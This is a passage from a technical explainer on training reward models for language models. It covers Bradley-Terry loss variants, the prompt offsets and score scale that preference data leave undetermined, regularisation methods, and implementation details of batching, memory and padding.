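| Soft label of 0.95 | $0.95 - \sigma(m)$ | 0.831 | 0.069 |
| Label smoothing at 0.9 | $0.9 - \sigma(m)$ | 0.781 | 0.019 |

A required gap mainly affects pairs that the model already orders correctly, while scaling has its largest absolute effect on pairs it gets wrong. This is why *HelpSteer2-Preference* favours scaling. For a strong preference with a predicted margin of 3, the loss is 0.693 with a required gap of 3 and 0.146 with scaling. When the predicted margin is −3, the loss is 6.0 with the required gap and 9.1 with scaling.

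Label smoothing makes the multiplier negative once the margin exceeds 2.2, so training then moves the two scores closer together. Xie and colleagues describe smoothing as a uniform reduction in the error term, which is true only below that margin.

Some of these changes also shift the margin that minimizes the loss. If 70% of judges prefer one response, the best margin under the ordinary loss is 0.85. Label smoothing at 0.9 lowers it to 0.66, and a required gap of 1 raises it to 1.43. Scaling leaves the best margin at 0.85 if both groups of judges feel equally strongly, but raises it to 1.95 if the majority's labels count three times as much as the minority's.

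Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these constants by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They instead learn thresholds that divide the scale of score differences into intervals, one for each grade. The multiplier is zero when the score difference is midway between a grade's two thresholds. For the strongest grade, which has no upper threshold, the formula is Llama 2's with a learned number in place of the fixed 3. The gradient still shrinks as the two responses' representations get closer.

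In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue, much as Xie and colleagues do, that Bradley-Terry models separate similar responses poorly. They add a required gap that grows when two responses have similar representations and similar scores. The multiplier, which has the form $1 - \sigma(m - \text{gap})$, can't exceed 1, which limits how much this can increase the gradient. For a pair with an error term of 0.6, even a very large gap raises the gradient by only two-thirds, while the two pairs in the first example differ by a factor of 100.

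In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Unified-Feedback, none of the variants beat the ordinary loss consistently:

| Loss | Gemma average | Llama average | Gemma average with NormBT added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.25 | 75.24 | 73.57 |
| Required gap | 71.23 | 74.15 | 72.30 |
| Scaled | 72.53 | 74.84 | 73.36 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 74.39 | 73.46 |

Adding NormBT improved every variant. It helped label smoothing most, which fits the idea that smoothing had further weakened already small updates. No combination beat NormBT with the ordinary loss.

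### Clipping and layer normalisation

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient when its length exceeds a set limit. Xie and colleagues clipped the gradient of the whole batch, which leaves each pair's share of that gradient unchanged. Clipping this way can only reduce the influence of batches with unusually large gradients. The Gemma model's average was 72.69 with a limit of 5 and 72.25 with a limit of 3.

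In its basic form, layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in each representation vector so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives all the vectors the same length $\ell$. Two such vectors at an angle $\theta$ are $2\ell\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so a pair separated by 90 degrees is still about 81 times as far apart as a pair separated by 1 degree.

Layer normalisation before the head gave the same average as the ordinary loss, 72.25, but a reasoning score about two points lower, 73.22. The paper lists identical scores in all four categories for layer normalisation and for clipping at 3, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

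### Larger models

A literature search found no independent replication of NormBT and no test on a backbone with more than 3 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from studies of other losses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the scaled loss to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model, based on the earlier HelpSteer2 comparison. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, 2025) reports gains at 8 billion parameters from a penalty that keeps the scores in a batch centred on zero.

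For the Skywork models, Liu and colleagues compared eight losses on a 27-billion-parameter backbone. The ordinary loss had the best RewardBench average, at 93.8%. Four alternatives were within half a point, including focal loss, which gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong. All eight losses depend only on the two scores, so the comparison doesn't test a correction for distance.

The same project does show that the ordinary loss can learn fine distinctions. Liu and colleagues' models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, trained on the version of the Skywork data that Xie and colleagues later used, scored 96.7% and 98.1% on reasoning. Xie and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.05% with the ordinary loss and 74.60% with NormBT.

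Model size may explain much of this difference, but the training also differed. Liu and colleagues used AdamW and made two passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 1,200 updates. Xie and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum and made one pass in batches of 256, or about 310 updates. If NormBT mainly helps close pairs catch up early in training, its advantage could shrink with a longer run or a different optimiser. A score of 98.1% also leaves less than two points to gain.

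## What score differences leave undetermined

Accuracy on preference pairs depends only on which response scores higher. Two reward models can have the same accuracy, and even the same loss, while one scores a pair 2 and 1 and the other scores it 102 and 101.

### Prompt offsets

Take any reward model and add to each score a quantity $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$. The margin of a preference pair becomes

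$$\big(r(x,y_c) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Adding any function $C$ of the prompt to the scores leaves the margin and the loss unchanged, because both responses in a standard pair answer the same prompt. More data of the same kind therefore won't determine $C$. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as underdetermined for this reason.

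If $C$ is the same for every prompt, it is a global constant, like the output bias, whose gradient is zero. A developer can remove it by subtracting one number from all the scores. No single correction can remove an offset that varies by prompt. For example, the offset might add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from the score of every answer about tax law, so the two sets of scores would not be comparable.

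Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts, just as results from two sports leagues whose teams never meet rank the teams within each league but don't show which league is stronger. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. If judges compared answers to different prompts, the margin would contain $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$, and enough of these comparisons would leave only a global constant undetermined. However, some of these comparisons would be odd to ask a judge to make, such as whether a recipe is better than a proof.

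### What sets the offsets in practice

A trained network still gives every response a definite score, and part of the offset in those scores comes from initialisation. In the earlier worked example, the topic weight stayed at its arbitrary initial value of 0.5, so it adds 0.5 to the score of every response on the topic.

Features that differ within pairs also create offsets between prompts. Suppose a model learns from judges' choices between answers to the same prompt to add 0.25 to the score for every hundred words. Typical scores will then be 1.25 higher for prompts that call for 600 words than for prompts that call for 100, although no judge compared an essay with a short answer. This difference follows from what the model learned about length, but the pairs aren't evidence for it, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would fit them equally well.

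The backbone usually maps two phrasings of the same question to similar representations, so their offsets tend to be similar too. *reWordBench* (2025) strengthens this tendency by penalizing differences between the scores of original and paraphrased inputs. This penalty doesn't set the overall level of the scores.

### Scale

Doubling every score doubles every margin and changes the loss, so the data do contain information about scale. It comes from disagreement. If 75% of labellers prefer one response, the average loss over their labels is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.75$, which gives

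$$m = \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \log 3 \approx 1.10$$

A larger margin would make the other 25% of labels too improbable.

If all the labels agree, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin is best. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The maximum-likelihood estimate is an infinite gap in strength, which means the first player always wins, though five games hardly justify that conclusion.

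Most preference pairs have only one label, so each pair taken alone is a unanimous case. Similar pairs with opposite labels limit the margin, unless the network memorises them all. Data cleaning can weaken this effect. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the developers averaged the three closest judgements. They discarded the roughly 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The remaining labels are more reliable but contain much less of the disagreement that would keep the scores from inflating.

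Inflation slows down as the margin grows. With a fixed backbone, the error term is close to $e^{-m}$ for large margins, so each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. When the backbone trains too, the representations can also move apart. Hong separates these effects by writing the margin as

$$m = \|w\|\;\|h_c - h_r\|\;\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weights and the difference in representations. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, $\|w\|$ was still close to its starting value of 1 after training. In the two 3-billion-parameter models, the representation distance grew throughout training and varied more and more from pair to pair. Most of the inflation therefore came from the backbone. Hong argues that the resulting spread in the lengths of the representations is a main reason why reward models do worse on unfamiliar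 data.

### Where offsets and scale matter

Suppose a reward model gives three responses to a prompt the scores 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, and a second model scores each response 5 points higher. Best-of-n sampling returns the same response with either model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, also compares responses to the same prompt. It converts each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely:

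$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the group of responses to one prompt. The offset raises the mean by 5 and cancels:

| | No offset | Offset of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.1, 1.1, 0.1 | 7.1, 6.1, 5.1 |
| Group-normalised advantages | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Responses that pass a threshold of 3 | None | All three |
| Best response, against one that scores 4 on another prompt | Loses | Wins |

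The last two rows describe common tasks. Developers use score thresholds to filter training data, and they compare scores across prompts to find where a language model does badly. If the offsets are uncontrolled, they may find only the prompts with low offsets.

Some reinforcement-learning methods also compare rewards across prompts. *When2Think* (2026) samples several responses per prompt and standardises the rewards of all the first responses across the batch, then all the second responses, and so on. Suppose the rewards came from a reward model, and a batch had two prompts, one with scores of 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1 and the other with 7.1, 6.1 and 5.1. The first responses have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so their advantages are −1 and 1. The second and third responses have the same advantages. The algorithm would make all three responses to the first prompt less likely and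 all three responses to the second more likely, regardless of their ranking within each prompt.

Normalising within a group removes real differences in quality between groups along with the offset, so three very bad responses can still receive advantages of 1, 0 and −1. Using a whole batch avoids this, but only works if rewards for different inputs are comparable. *Harmonizing Semantic and Collaborative in LLMs* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, uses a batch average because normalising within a group can amplify unreliable signals when the original sample is poor.

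With the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the policy that maximises the expected reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1, so a prompt offset cancels here as well. It can still add noise when training uses a limited number of responses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that a prompt-dependent constant that brings the mean reward close to zero can make training more stable.

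Scale does not cancel in this formula. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so inflated scores weaken the penalty. GRPO removes the scale by dividing by the standard deviation, but some related methods skip this step. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) only subtracts the group mean in its main experiments, so doubling the scores would double the advantages.

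Eisenstein and colleagues encountered offsets when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. If a cautious developer takes the lower score for each response, B wins by 1 to 0. Adding an offset of 5 to both of the second model's scores would make them 5 and 6, and A would win by 3 to 1, although neither model's preference has changed. Averaging the models' scores avoids this problem because an offset on a prompt shifts both responses' averages by the same amount.

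### Centring the scores

For InstructGPT, OpenAI adjusted the reward model's bias before reinforcement learning so that example responses written by labellers had a mean score of zero. This takes almost no computation and leaves score differences unchanged, but it sets only the constant shared by all prompts. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt would also remove the offset specific to that prompt, but it would require a reference for every prompt and an extra model call to score it.

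Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

$$L_{\text{centred}} = L + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

with a small positive $\eta$, averaged over the pairs. (Their paper adds the penalty to a likelihood that training maximises, where it should have a minus sign.) TRL, Hugging Face's training library, offers this penalty as an option.

The penalty's derivative is the same for both scores, so it pushes them up or down together. Scores of 7.1 and 5.1 would move toward 1 and −1, keeping their margin of 2. The penalty determines the prompt offset but doesn't limit the scale, since scores of 100 and −100 also add up to zero.

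If the dataset contains every pair among three or more responses to a prompt, the penalty has a side effect. The three sums $r_a + r_b$, $r_a + r_c$ and $r_b + r_c$ can all be zero only if every score is zero. For $n$ responses, the penalties add up to

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i + r_j)^2 = (n-2)\sum_i r_i^2 + \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

With two responses, only the second term remains, and it centres the scores. With more than two, the first term also shrinks the differences between the scores.

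A score of zero now means halfway between the scores of two training responses to the same prompt. That midpoint is zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so a positive score doesn't show that a response is good enough to use. This doesn't matter much for an ensemble, because its members only need a common reference point.

*BaseReward* (2025) tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 on a reward model for images and text, and left the penalty out of the default training. The offset doesn't affect accuracy on pairs, so that accuracy can't be used to check whether centring has worked.

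### Batch sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong's batch sum-to-zero regularisation applies a penalty to all the scores in a batch. For $B$ pairs, and so $2B$ scores, the paper gives it as

$$L_{\text{BSR}} = \Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{k=1}^{2B} r_k\Big)^2$$

A penalty on the square of the batch's mean score would control only the average level of the scores, because its derivative is the same for every score in the batch. One prompt could have an offset of 5 and another an offset of −5 without any penalty.

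The gradient in the same paper is different. It is proportional to each response's own score, which matches the mean of the squares:

$$\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{k=1}^{2B} r_k^2$$

For scores of 10, −10, 3 and −3, the squared mean is 0 and the mean of the squares is 54.5. Only the mean of the squares pulls each score toward zero, which limits both the scale of the scores and prompt offsets. Hong describes the penalty as acting on outliers in both directions, which also fits the mean of the squares. Anyone reusing the method should check which formula the released code contains.

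Hong compared the penalty with other ways to limit inflation. A hinge loss, $\max(0, k - m)$, stops rewarding a wider margin once it reaches $k$, but leaves the offset free. Another loss replaces the margin with

$$\frac{r_c - r_r}{\sqrt{r_c^2 + r_r^2}}$$

This fraction can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so the model never gives the judge's choice a probability above 80.4%. The fraction reaches that limit when the two scores are equal and opposite. This discourages adding the same constant to both scores but leaves their scale undetermined, since scores of 1 and −1 have the same loss as scores of 100 and −100.

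Batch regularisation did better than these alternatives on new prompts or responses from new language models, as judged by another reward model instead of humans. Hong reports a gain of more than 5% with an 8-billion-parameter backbone on the harder questions in RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. A policy trained on the resulting scores produced responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

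Xie and colleagues found no such benefit for a smaller model. With gemma-2b-it and 80,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, the RewardBench average was 72.23 with batch regularisation and 72.25 without it. The safety score rose by about one point and the reasoning score fell by about one. The method needs little extra computation, but it adds a weight to tune, and a weight that pulls scores too strongly toward zero would shrink margins that the labels support.

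### Imaginary comparisons

Statisticians can also prevent infinite gaps by adding imaginary games to the data. In one method that Glickman describes, each player receives a fraction $\delta$ of a win and $\delta$ of a loss against every rival. After one real win, the winner's estimated chance of winning again is

$$\frac{1+\delta}{1+2\delta}$$

Setting $\delta = 1/98$ gives a probability of 99%, or a margin of 4.60. Label smoothing with a target of 0.9 has the same effect on the best margin as $\delta = 1/8$. The added games depend only on differences in strength, so they limit the scale of the scores but don't determine their offset.

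Glickman's other method adds a phantom player whose strength is always zero. Every real player gets $\rho$ wins and $\rho$ losses against it. Applied to a reward model, this would add the following penalty for each response:

$$-\rho\,\big[\log\sigma(r) + \log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

The penalty is smallest at a score of zero. It behaves like a squared penalty near zero and grows only linearly for large scores, so it both fixes the offset and restrains the scale. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and a single pair has one label, the best scores are about 1.38 and −1.38. Glickman tested both methods on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, where they closely matched an ordinary squared penalty. For responses, using the phantom player also means assuming that typical quality is the same for every prompt.

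Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, restrain the scale with a prior on the preference probability. Their network reads some example preferences along with each response and returns a utility $u$ and a confidence value. Together, the outputs for two responses give a probability distribution over the chance that a judge prefers the chosen one, with a mean of $\sigma(u_c - u_r)$. Training penalises departures from a uniform distribution. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the best mean for a pair is

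$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{2 + 1/\lambda}$$

A weight of 1 gives a mean of 2/3 and a margin of 0.69, while a weight of 0.1 gives 11/12 and 2.40. The weight falls as the number of examples grows, so the model can become more certain. But adding the same constant to both utilities still changes nothing, so the offset remains undetermined. The finite optimum rules out infinite margins. Hong, Tang and Wang present it as a guarantee against over-optimisation, but a policy could still find bad responses that the model scores too highly.

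### Absolute ratings

A rating of a single response contains information about its level that a comparison lacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, train on both kinds of data. Two heads share a backbone. One head, with weights $w$, learns from preference pairs, and the other, with weights $W$, predicts ratings $t$ for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness:

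$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log\sigma\big(w^\top(h_c - h_r)\big) + \|W^\top h - t\|^2$$

The squared error gives the ratings head a definite offset and scale. If the correct rating is 3, a prediction of 8 has a squared error of 25. The preference head still learns only from score differences, so its offset remains undetermined, although the ratings affect the representations it uses. The ratings head alone is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs a quality threshold. Zhang and colleagues also test an average of the two heads' outputs, which would include part of the preference head's offset.

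Joint training of gemma-2b-it on 40,000 preference pairs and about 20,000 rated responses raised the preference head's RewardBench average from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the ratings head's average rose from 66.0 to 79.9. The comparison models each trained on only one of the two datasets, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data. In a best-of-n test with the Gemma model, a larger reward model scored the selected responses. As $n$ grew, the scores fell for the ordinary model's selections but kept rising for the joint model's.

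Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the average predicted rating is at least $c$ times the preference score minus a constant $\varepsilon$. This links the two scales only weakly. The inequality is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, because the proof assumes that the representations have limited length, and for given heads a large enough $\varepsilon$ would then always satisfy it.

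Another option is to train on ratings first. HelpSteer2's developers could compare ratings and preferences on the same responses because annotators rated both responses before choosing between them. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on helpfulness ratings averaged 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A model that started from the ratings model and was then trained with Bradley-Terry reached 92.7. The ratings give this last model meaningful offsets at the start, but the later loss does nothing to preserve them.

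Rating responses takes annotators time, and the ratings miss some fine distinctions. In 45.5% of HelpSteer2 response pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

### Pass marks, ties and score distributions

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) obtains comparisons across prompts from a simpler kind of rating, in which annotators mark each machine-generated video as a pass or a fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. Each pass is then preferred to each fail, even if the videos come from different prompts. These pairs train the network to put all prompts on one scale, leaving only a global constant undetermined. A developer can then choose a threshold between the typical scores of passes and fails.

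Lian and colleagues also label pairs of passing videos as ties, which limits how far one can score above the other. They don't label pairs of failing videos as ties, because one may be much worse than the other. Ties between responses to the same prompt would restrain the scale of the scores but couldn't determine their offset.

Five annotators agreed on 77.3% of pass-or-fail judgements and 54.7% of comparisons, and the gap remained after a correction for chance. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier than numerical scores, so which format is easier probably depends on how simple the absolute question is. Pass-or-fail labelling assumes that a pass means the same thing for every prompt, and it treats passing responses as tied even when they differ in quality.

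*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. If $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected responses deserve rating $s$, the model's probability for the judge's choice is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_s p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t)$$

A fixed scale keeps ratings from growing without limit, but it doesn't give them an absolute meaning. Ratings of 9 and 8 predict the judge's choice as well as ratings of 2 and 1 do. Training on preferences alone pushes the chosen response toward the top of the scale and the rejected one toward the bottom, even if both are excellent.

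The method therefore has annotators label some of the training data "good", "normal" or "bad", and concentrates each labelled response's probability in the matching part of the scale. Two good responses can then both receive high ratings, with the preferred one still rated higher. In models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, adding the labels changed average accuracy on pairs only slightly, by between −0.3 and 0.7 points over four benchmarks.

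## Batching, memory and correctness in the training code

Nearly all of these losses depend on the difference between two scores, so the training program can't compute the gradient for either response until it has scored both. This determines how much memory a training step needs, and it lets some coding mistakes go unnoticed.

### One training step

In a small example, the prompt has three tokens, the chosen response has four and the rejected response has two, counting each response's closing token. The program joins each response to the prompt and converts the text to token IDs. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the manual page for the reward trainer in its TRL library, describes this step, including the chat template that TRL applies when the data are conversations.

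The sequences now have seven and five tokens. A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular array, so the program pads the shorter sequence with filler tokens. It also builds an attention mask, which marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0:

```
chosen     P1 P2 P3 C1 C2  C3  END     mask 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
rejected   P1 P2 P3 R1 END PAD PAD     mask 1 1 1 1 1 0 0
```

The backbone returns a vector for every position. The program uses the vector at the last real token, which is position 7 in the first row and position 5 in the second. Lambert's example code finds this position by adding up the ones in the mask. The head turns the two vectors into scores, and the program computes the loss from their difference, backpropagates and updates the weights.

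A real batch contains several pairs. TRL's default is eight per GPU, which makes 16 rows.

### One pass or two

Lambert's code calls the model once on the chosen rows and once on the rejected rows. So did an early version of TRL's trainer from Hugging Face (2023), and so does EasyDeL, a training library for the JAX framework. TRL now builds a single batch by default. Hugging Face's *Data collators* prints an example of the function that does this: it lists all the chosen sequences, then all the rejected ones, and pads them together. One call can then score everything:

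```
scores   = model(chosen_rows + rejected_rows)
r_c, r_r = first half of scores, second half of scores
loss     = mean(-logsigmoid(r_c - r_r))
```

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.collate_fn*, part of the NeMo RL library, alternates chosen and rejected rows, so the code that subtracts the scores has to pair neighbouring rows.

Scoring the chosen and rejected responses in one pass or two gives the same scores and the same gradient, apart from rounding, if the rows of a batch don't influence one another. An ordinary transformer without dropout meets this condition because each token attends only to tokens in its own row. The condition fails in a mixture-of-experts model with limited capacity, where tokens from all the rows share a limited number of places in each sub-network.

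Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* explains that TRL joins the chosen and rejected inputs because one forward pass is faster than two with fully sharded data parallel training (FSDP). Under FSDP, each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights. Before computing a layer, it collects the rest of that layer's weights from the other GPUs, and afterwards it discards them. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so with eight GPUs, each one receives about 14 gigabytes per forward pass. Two forward passes raise that to 28 gigabytes and also double the traffic in the backward pass.

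One pass can waste more computation on padding than two. If the longest chosen sequence in a batch of eight pairs has 900 tokens and the longest rejected one has 500, two passes process $8 \times 900 + 8 \times 500 = 11{,}200$ positions, while one pass processes $16 \times 900 = 14{,}400$. Packing avoids most of this padding by placing several sequences end to end in one row, with a mask that stops them from attending to one another. The training library OpenRLHF offers packing for reward models, and its *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* reports a speed-up of two to three times for ordinary fine-tuning.

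### What the program keeps in memory

Backpropagation needs the activations, the intermediate values that each layer computed on the forward pass. If the loss had a separate target for each response, the program could process one response, backpropagate, free its activations and move on to the next. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the gradient on the chosen score depends on the rejected score, so the program holds both sets of activations at once, whether it scores the two responses in one forward call or two.

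Most programs reduce the amount with gradient checkpointing, which TRL turns on by default and OpenRLHF's example command also uses. The program stores only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes everything inside a layer when the backward pass reaches it. For a backbone with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a sequence of 2,000 tokens then needs

$$2{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.52 \text{ gigabytes}$$

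A pair needs 1.05 gigabytes and eight pairs need 8.4, on top of the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's own records.

If eight pairs don't fit in memory, the program can process one pair at a time and add up the gradients before it updates the weights. This gives the same result, since the batch loss is an average over pairs. This method doesn't help when a single pair is too large, such as when both responses are long transcripts.

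### Backpropagating one response at a time

A pair can be split too, at the cost of extra computation. Once both scores are known, the error term is just a number, and the gradient is that number times the difference between two separate gradients. So the program can compute the scores first and come back for the gradients:

```
without storing activations:
    r_c = model(prompt, chosen)
    r_r = model(prompt, rejected)
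e = sigmoid(r_r - r_c)                        # the error term, now fixed

backpropagate(-e * model(prompt, chosen))     # then free the activations
backpropagate(+e * model(prompt, rejected))   # adds to the same gradient
update the weights
```

For a batch of $N$ pairs, the program divides each coefficient by $N$. The gradient is exact as long as the weights don't change until both responses have contributed to it. Peak activation memory falls from the total for both responses to the amount needed for the longer one.

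A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. With responses of equal length, an ordinary step therefore takes $2 \times (1 + 2) = 6$ units, and this version takes $2 \times (1 + 1 + 2) = 8$, a third more. Changing the order reduces this to 7 units with the same peak memory. The program scores the chosen response without storing activations, then scores the rejected one and keeps its activations. It can then compute the error term and backpropagate through the rejected response immediately, so only the chosen one needs a second forward pass. With gradient checkpointing, which already repeats each forward pass once, the ordinary step takes 8 units, this version takes 10, and the reordered version takes 9.

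Random operations must give the same results in both runs. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero on each call, so the second run can produce a different score. The program would then multiply the gradient from one run by an error term from the other, and the product would not be the gradient of the loss. The program can save the state of the random number generator before the first run and restore it before the second, or it can leave dropout off, as TRL does by default.

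Computing the coefficient $e$ as $1 - \sigma(m)$ in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, gives exactly zero for margins above about 6.2, because $\sigma(m)$ rounds to 1. Computing it as $\sigma(-m)$ avoids this.

### Sharing the prompt

Both rows begin with the same prompt, and without dropout its vectors are the same in both, so an ordinary training step computes them twice for nothing. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, place the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in one sequence, so that the prompt appears only once. They change two things to keep the results the same:

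- A mask stops the tokens of the rejected response from attending to those of the chosen one. Attention in the other direction is impossible anyway, because the chosen response comes first.
- The position numbers of the rejected response start again from the end of the prompt, as if the chosen response weren't there.

A reward model would produce one score at the end of each response. On the backward pass, the gradients from the two responses add up at the prompt's positions and then go through the layers once for the prompt, so this pass also takes less computation.

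For a prompt of $p$ tokens and two responses of $c$ tokens each, the number of tokens falls from $2(p+c)$ to $p+2c$. If time is proportional to the number of tokens, the speed-up is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

This is 1.33 when the prompt and the responses have equal lengths, and it approaches 2 for very long prompts.

Wang and Hegde measured the speed-up for DPO on eight H100 GPUs. The comparison is with FlashAttention-3, a fast attention program that doesn't easily accept such masks. The third column applies the formula to each dataset's median ratio of prompt length to response length, so it is only a rough guide:

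| Dataset | Prompt-to-response ratio | Formula | Measured | Measured, both with packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara (long chats) | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF (short chats) | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO (mathematics) | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-HelpSteer (chat) | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| TLDR (Reddit summaries) | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

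Without packing, prompt sharing sped up training least on short sequences, because they leave the GPU partly idle and removing tokens then saves little time. Packing alone made training 1.4 to 3.3 times as fast on these datasets. It gave a larger speedup than prompt sharing on all six, so a developer who has neither should probably add packing first.

Wang and Hegde report that the method does not affect convergence and slightly reduces memory use. They expect it to work for other training on pairs. It should suit reward models, because almost all of their computation is in the backbone. However, they measured the speed-ups for DPO, which also runs a reference model and computes a probability for every response token.

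### More than two responses

When the judge ranks $K$ responses to a prompt, the ranking contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. A ranking of nine has 36 pairs, and scoring each pair separately would take 72 passes through the network. Because a response has the same score in every pair, it's enough to score each response once, in nine passes, and then subtract the scores in each of the 36 pairs.

The gradient also needs only one backward pass per response, because the program can add up the pushes on each score before it backpropagates, as Burges did for RankNet. Suppose four responses all have the same score. Every margin is zero, so each pair pushes its better response up by 0.5 and its worse one down by 0.5:

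| Rank | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | $2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | $0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.5$ |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | $-3 \times 0.5 = -1.5$ |

The gradients with respect to the four scores always add up to zero, because each pair contributes two equal and opposite terms. If the loss is the average over the six pairs instead of the sum, each gradient is divided by six.

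Memory use grows with $K$ because an ordinary step holds the activations of all $K$ responses until it has computed every score. Backpropagating one response at a time therefore saves more memory than it does for pairs. With nine responses, it reduces nine sets of activations to one for the same one-third increase in computation. Sharing the prompt also saves more as $K$ grows. With a 1,000-token prompt and nine 200-token responses, it reduces the total from 10,800 tokens to 2,800.

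OpenAI kept rankings together for a different reason when it trained InstructGPT's reward model in 2022. When its researchers split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass over the data. A response from a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the network could train on the same text in eight separate updates. The researchers then put all the comparisons from a prompt into one batch element and averaged the losses, so that each response was used in only one update per pass. Accuracy and loss on held-out data improved.

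This change stopped the repeated updates, and the averaging also gave each prompt equal weight. In the shuffled data, a ranking of nine responses had counted six times as much as a ranking of four. OpenAI attributed the overfitting to repetition, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Lambert reports that developers most often train reward models for only one pass, to avoid overfitting. The Skywork models were trained for two and still ranked nearly all of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, so some repetition can be harmless, at least for large backbones and carefully selected data. TRL defaults to three passes in random order, and its trainer takes records that each hold one chosen and one rejected response. A developer who splits rankings of nine responses into pairs and keeps these defaults would therefore use each response in up to 24 updates.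 A custom function that keeps each ranking in one batch could avoid this.

### Faults that break the comparison

Sharing the weights guarantees equal treatment only if the code around the network also treats both responses equally.

Dropout zeroes activations at random, independently for each row, whether the chosen and rejected responses go through the network in one pass or two. Two copies of the same response therefore get different scores. This noise favours neither side on average, but it makes small margins unreliable. If the noise in the margin between two identical responses has a standard deviation of 0.4, their average loss is about 0.71 instead of 0.693.

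Lambert's code finds the last real token by adding up the mask, which works only if the padding is on the right. If a sequence of 60 tokens has 40 padding tokens on its left, the code reads the vector at position 60, which belongs to the sequence's 20th token instead of its last. OpenRLHF's example for loading a trained model reads the last position in the row. This is correct for the left-padded inputs it specifies, but in a batch from TRL's function, which pads on the right, that position would be padding.

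Nikulkov found that a score read partway through a response can be little better than a guess, so code that reads the score too early can ruin a good model without causing an error message.

A related problem arises when a tokeniser has no padding token, because TRL then uses the end-of-sequence token as padding. Code that identifies padding by token ID instead of the mask will treat the real end-of-sequence token as padding and read the score one position too early.

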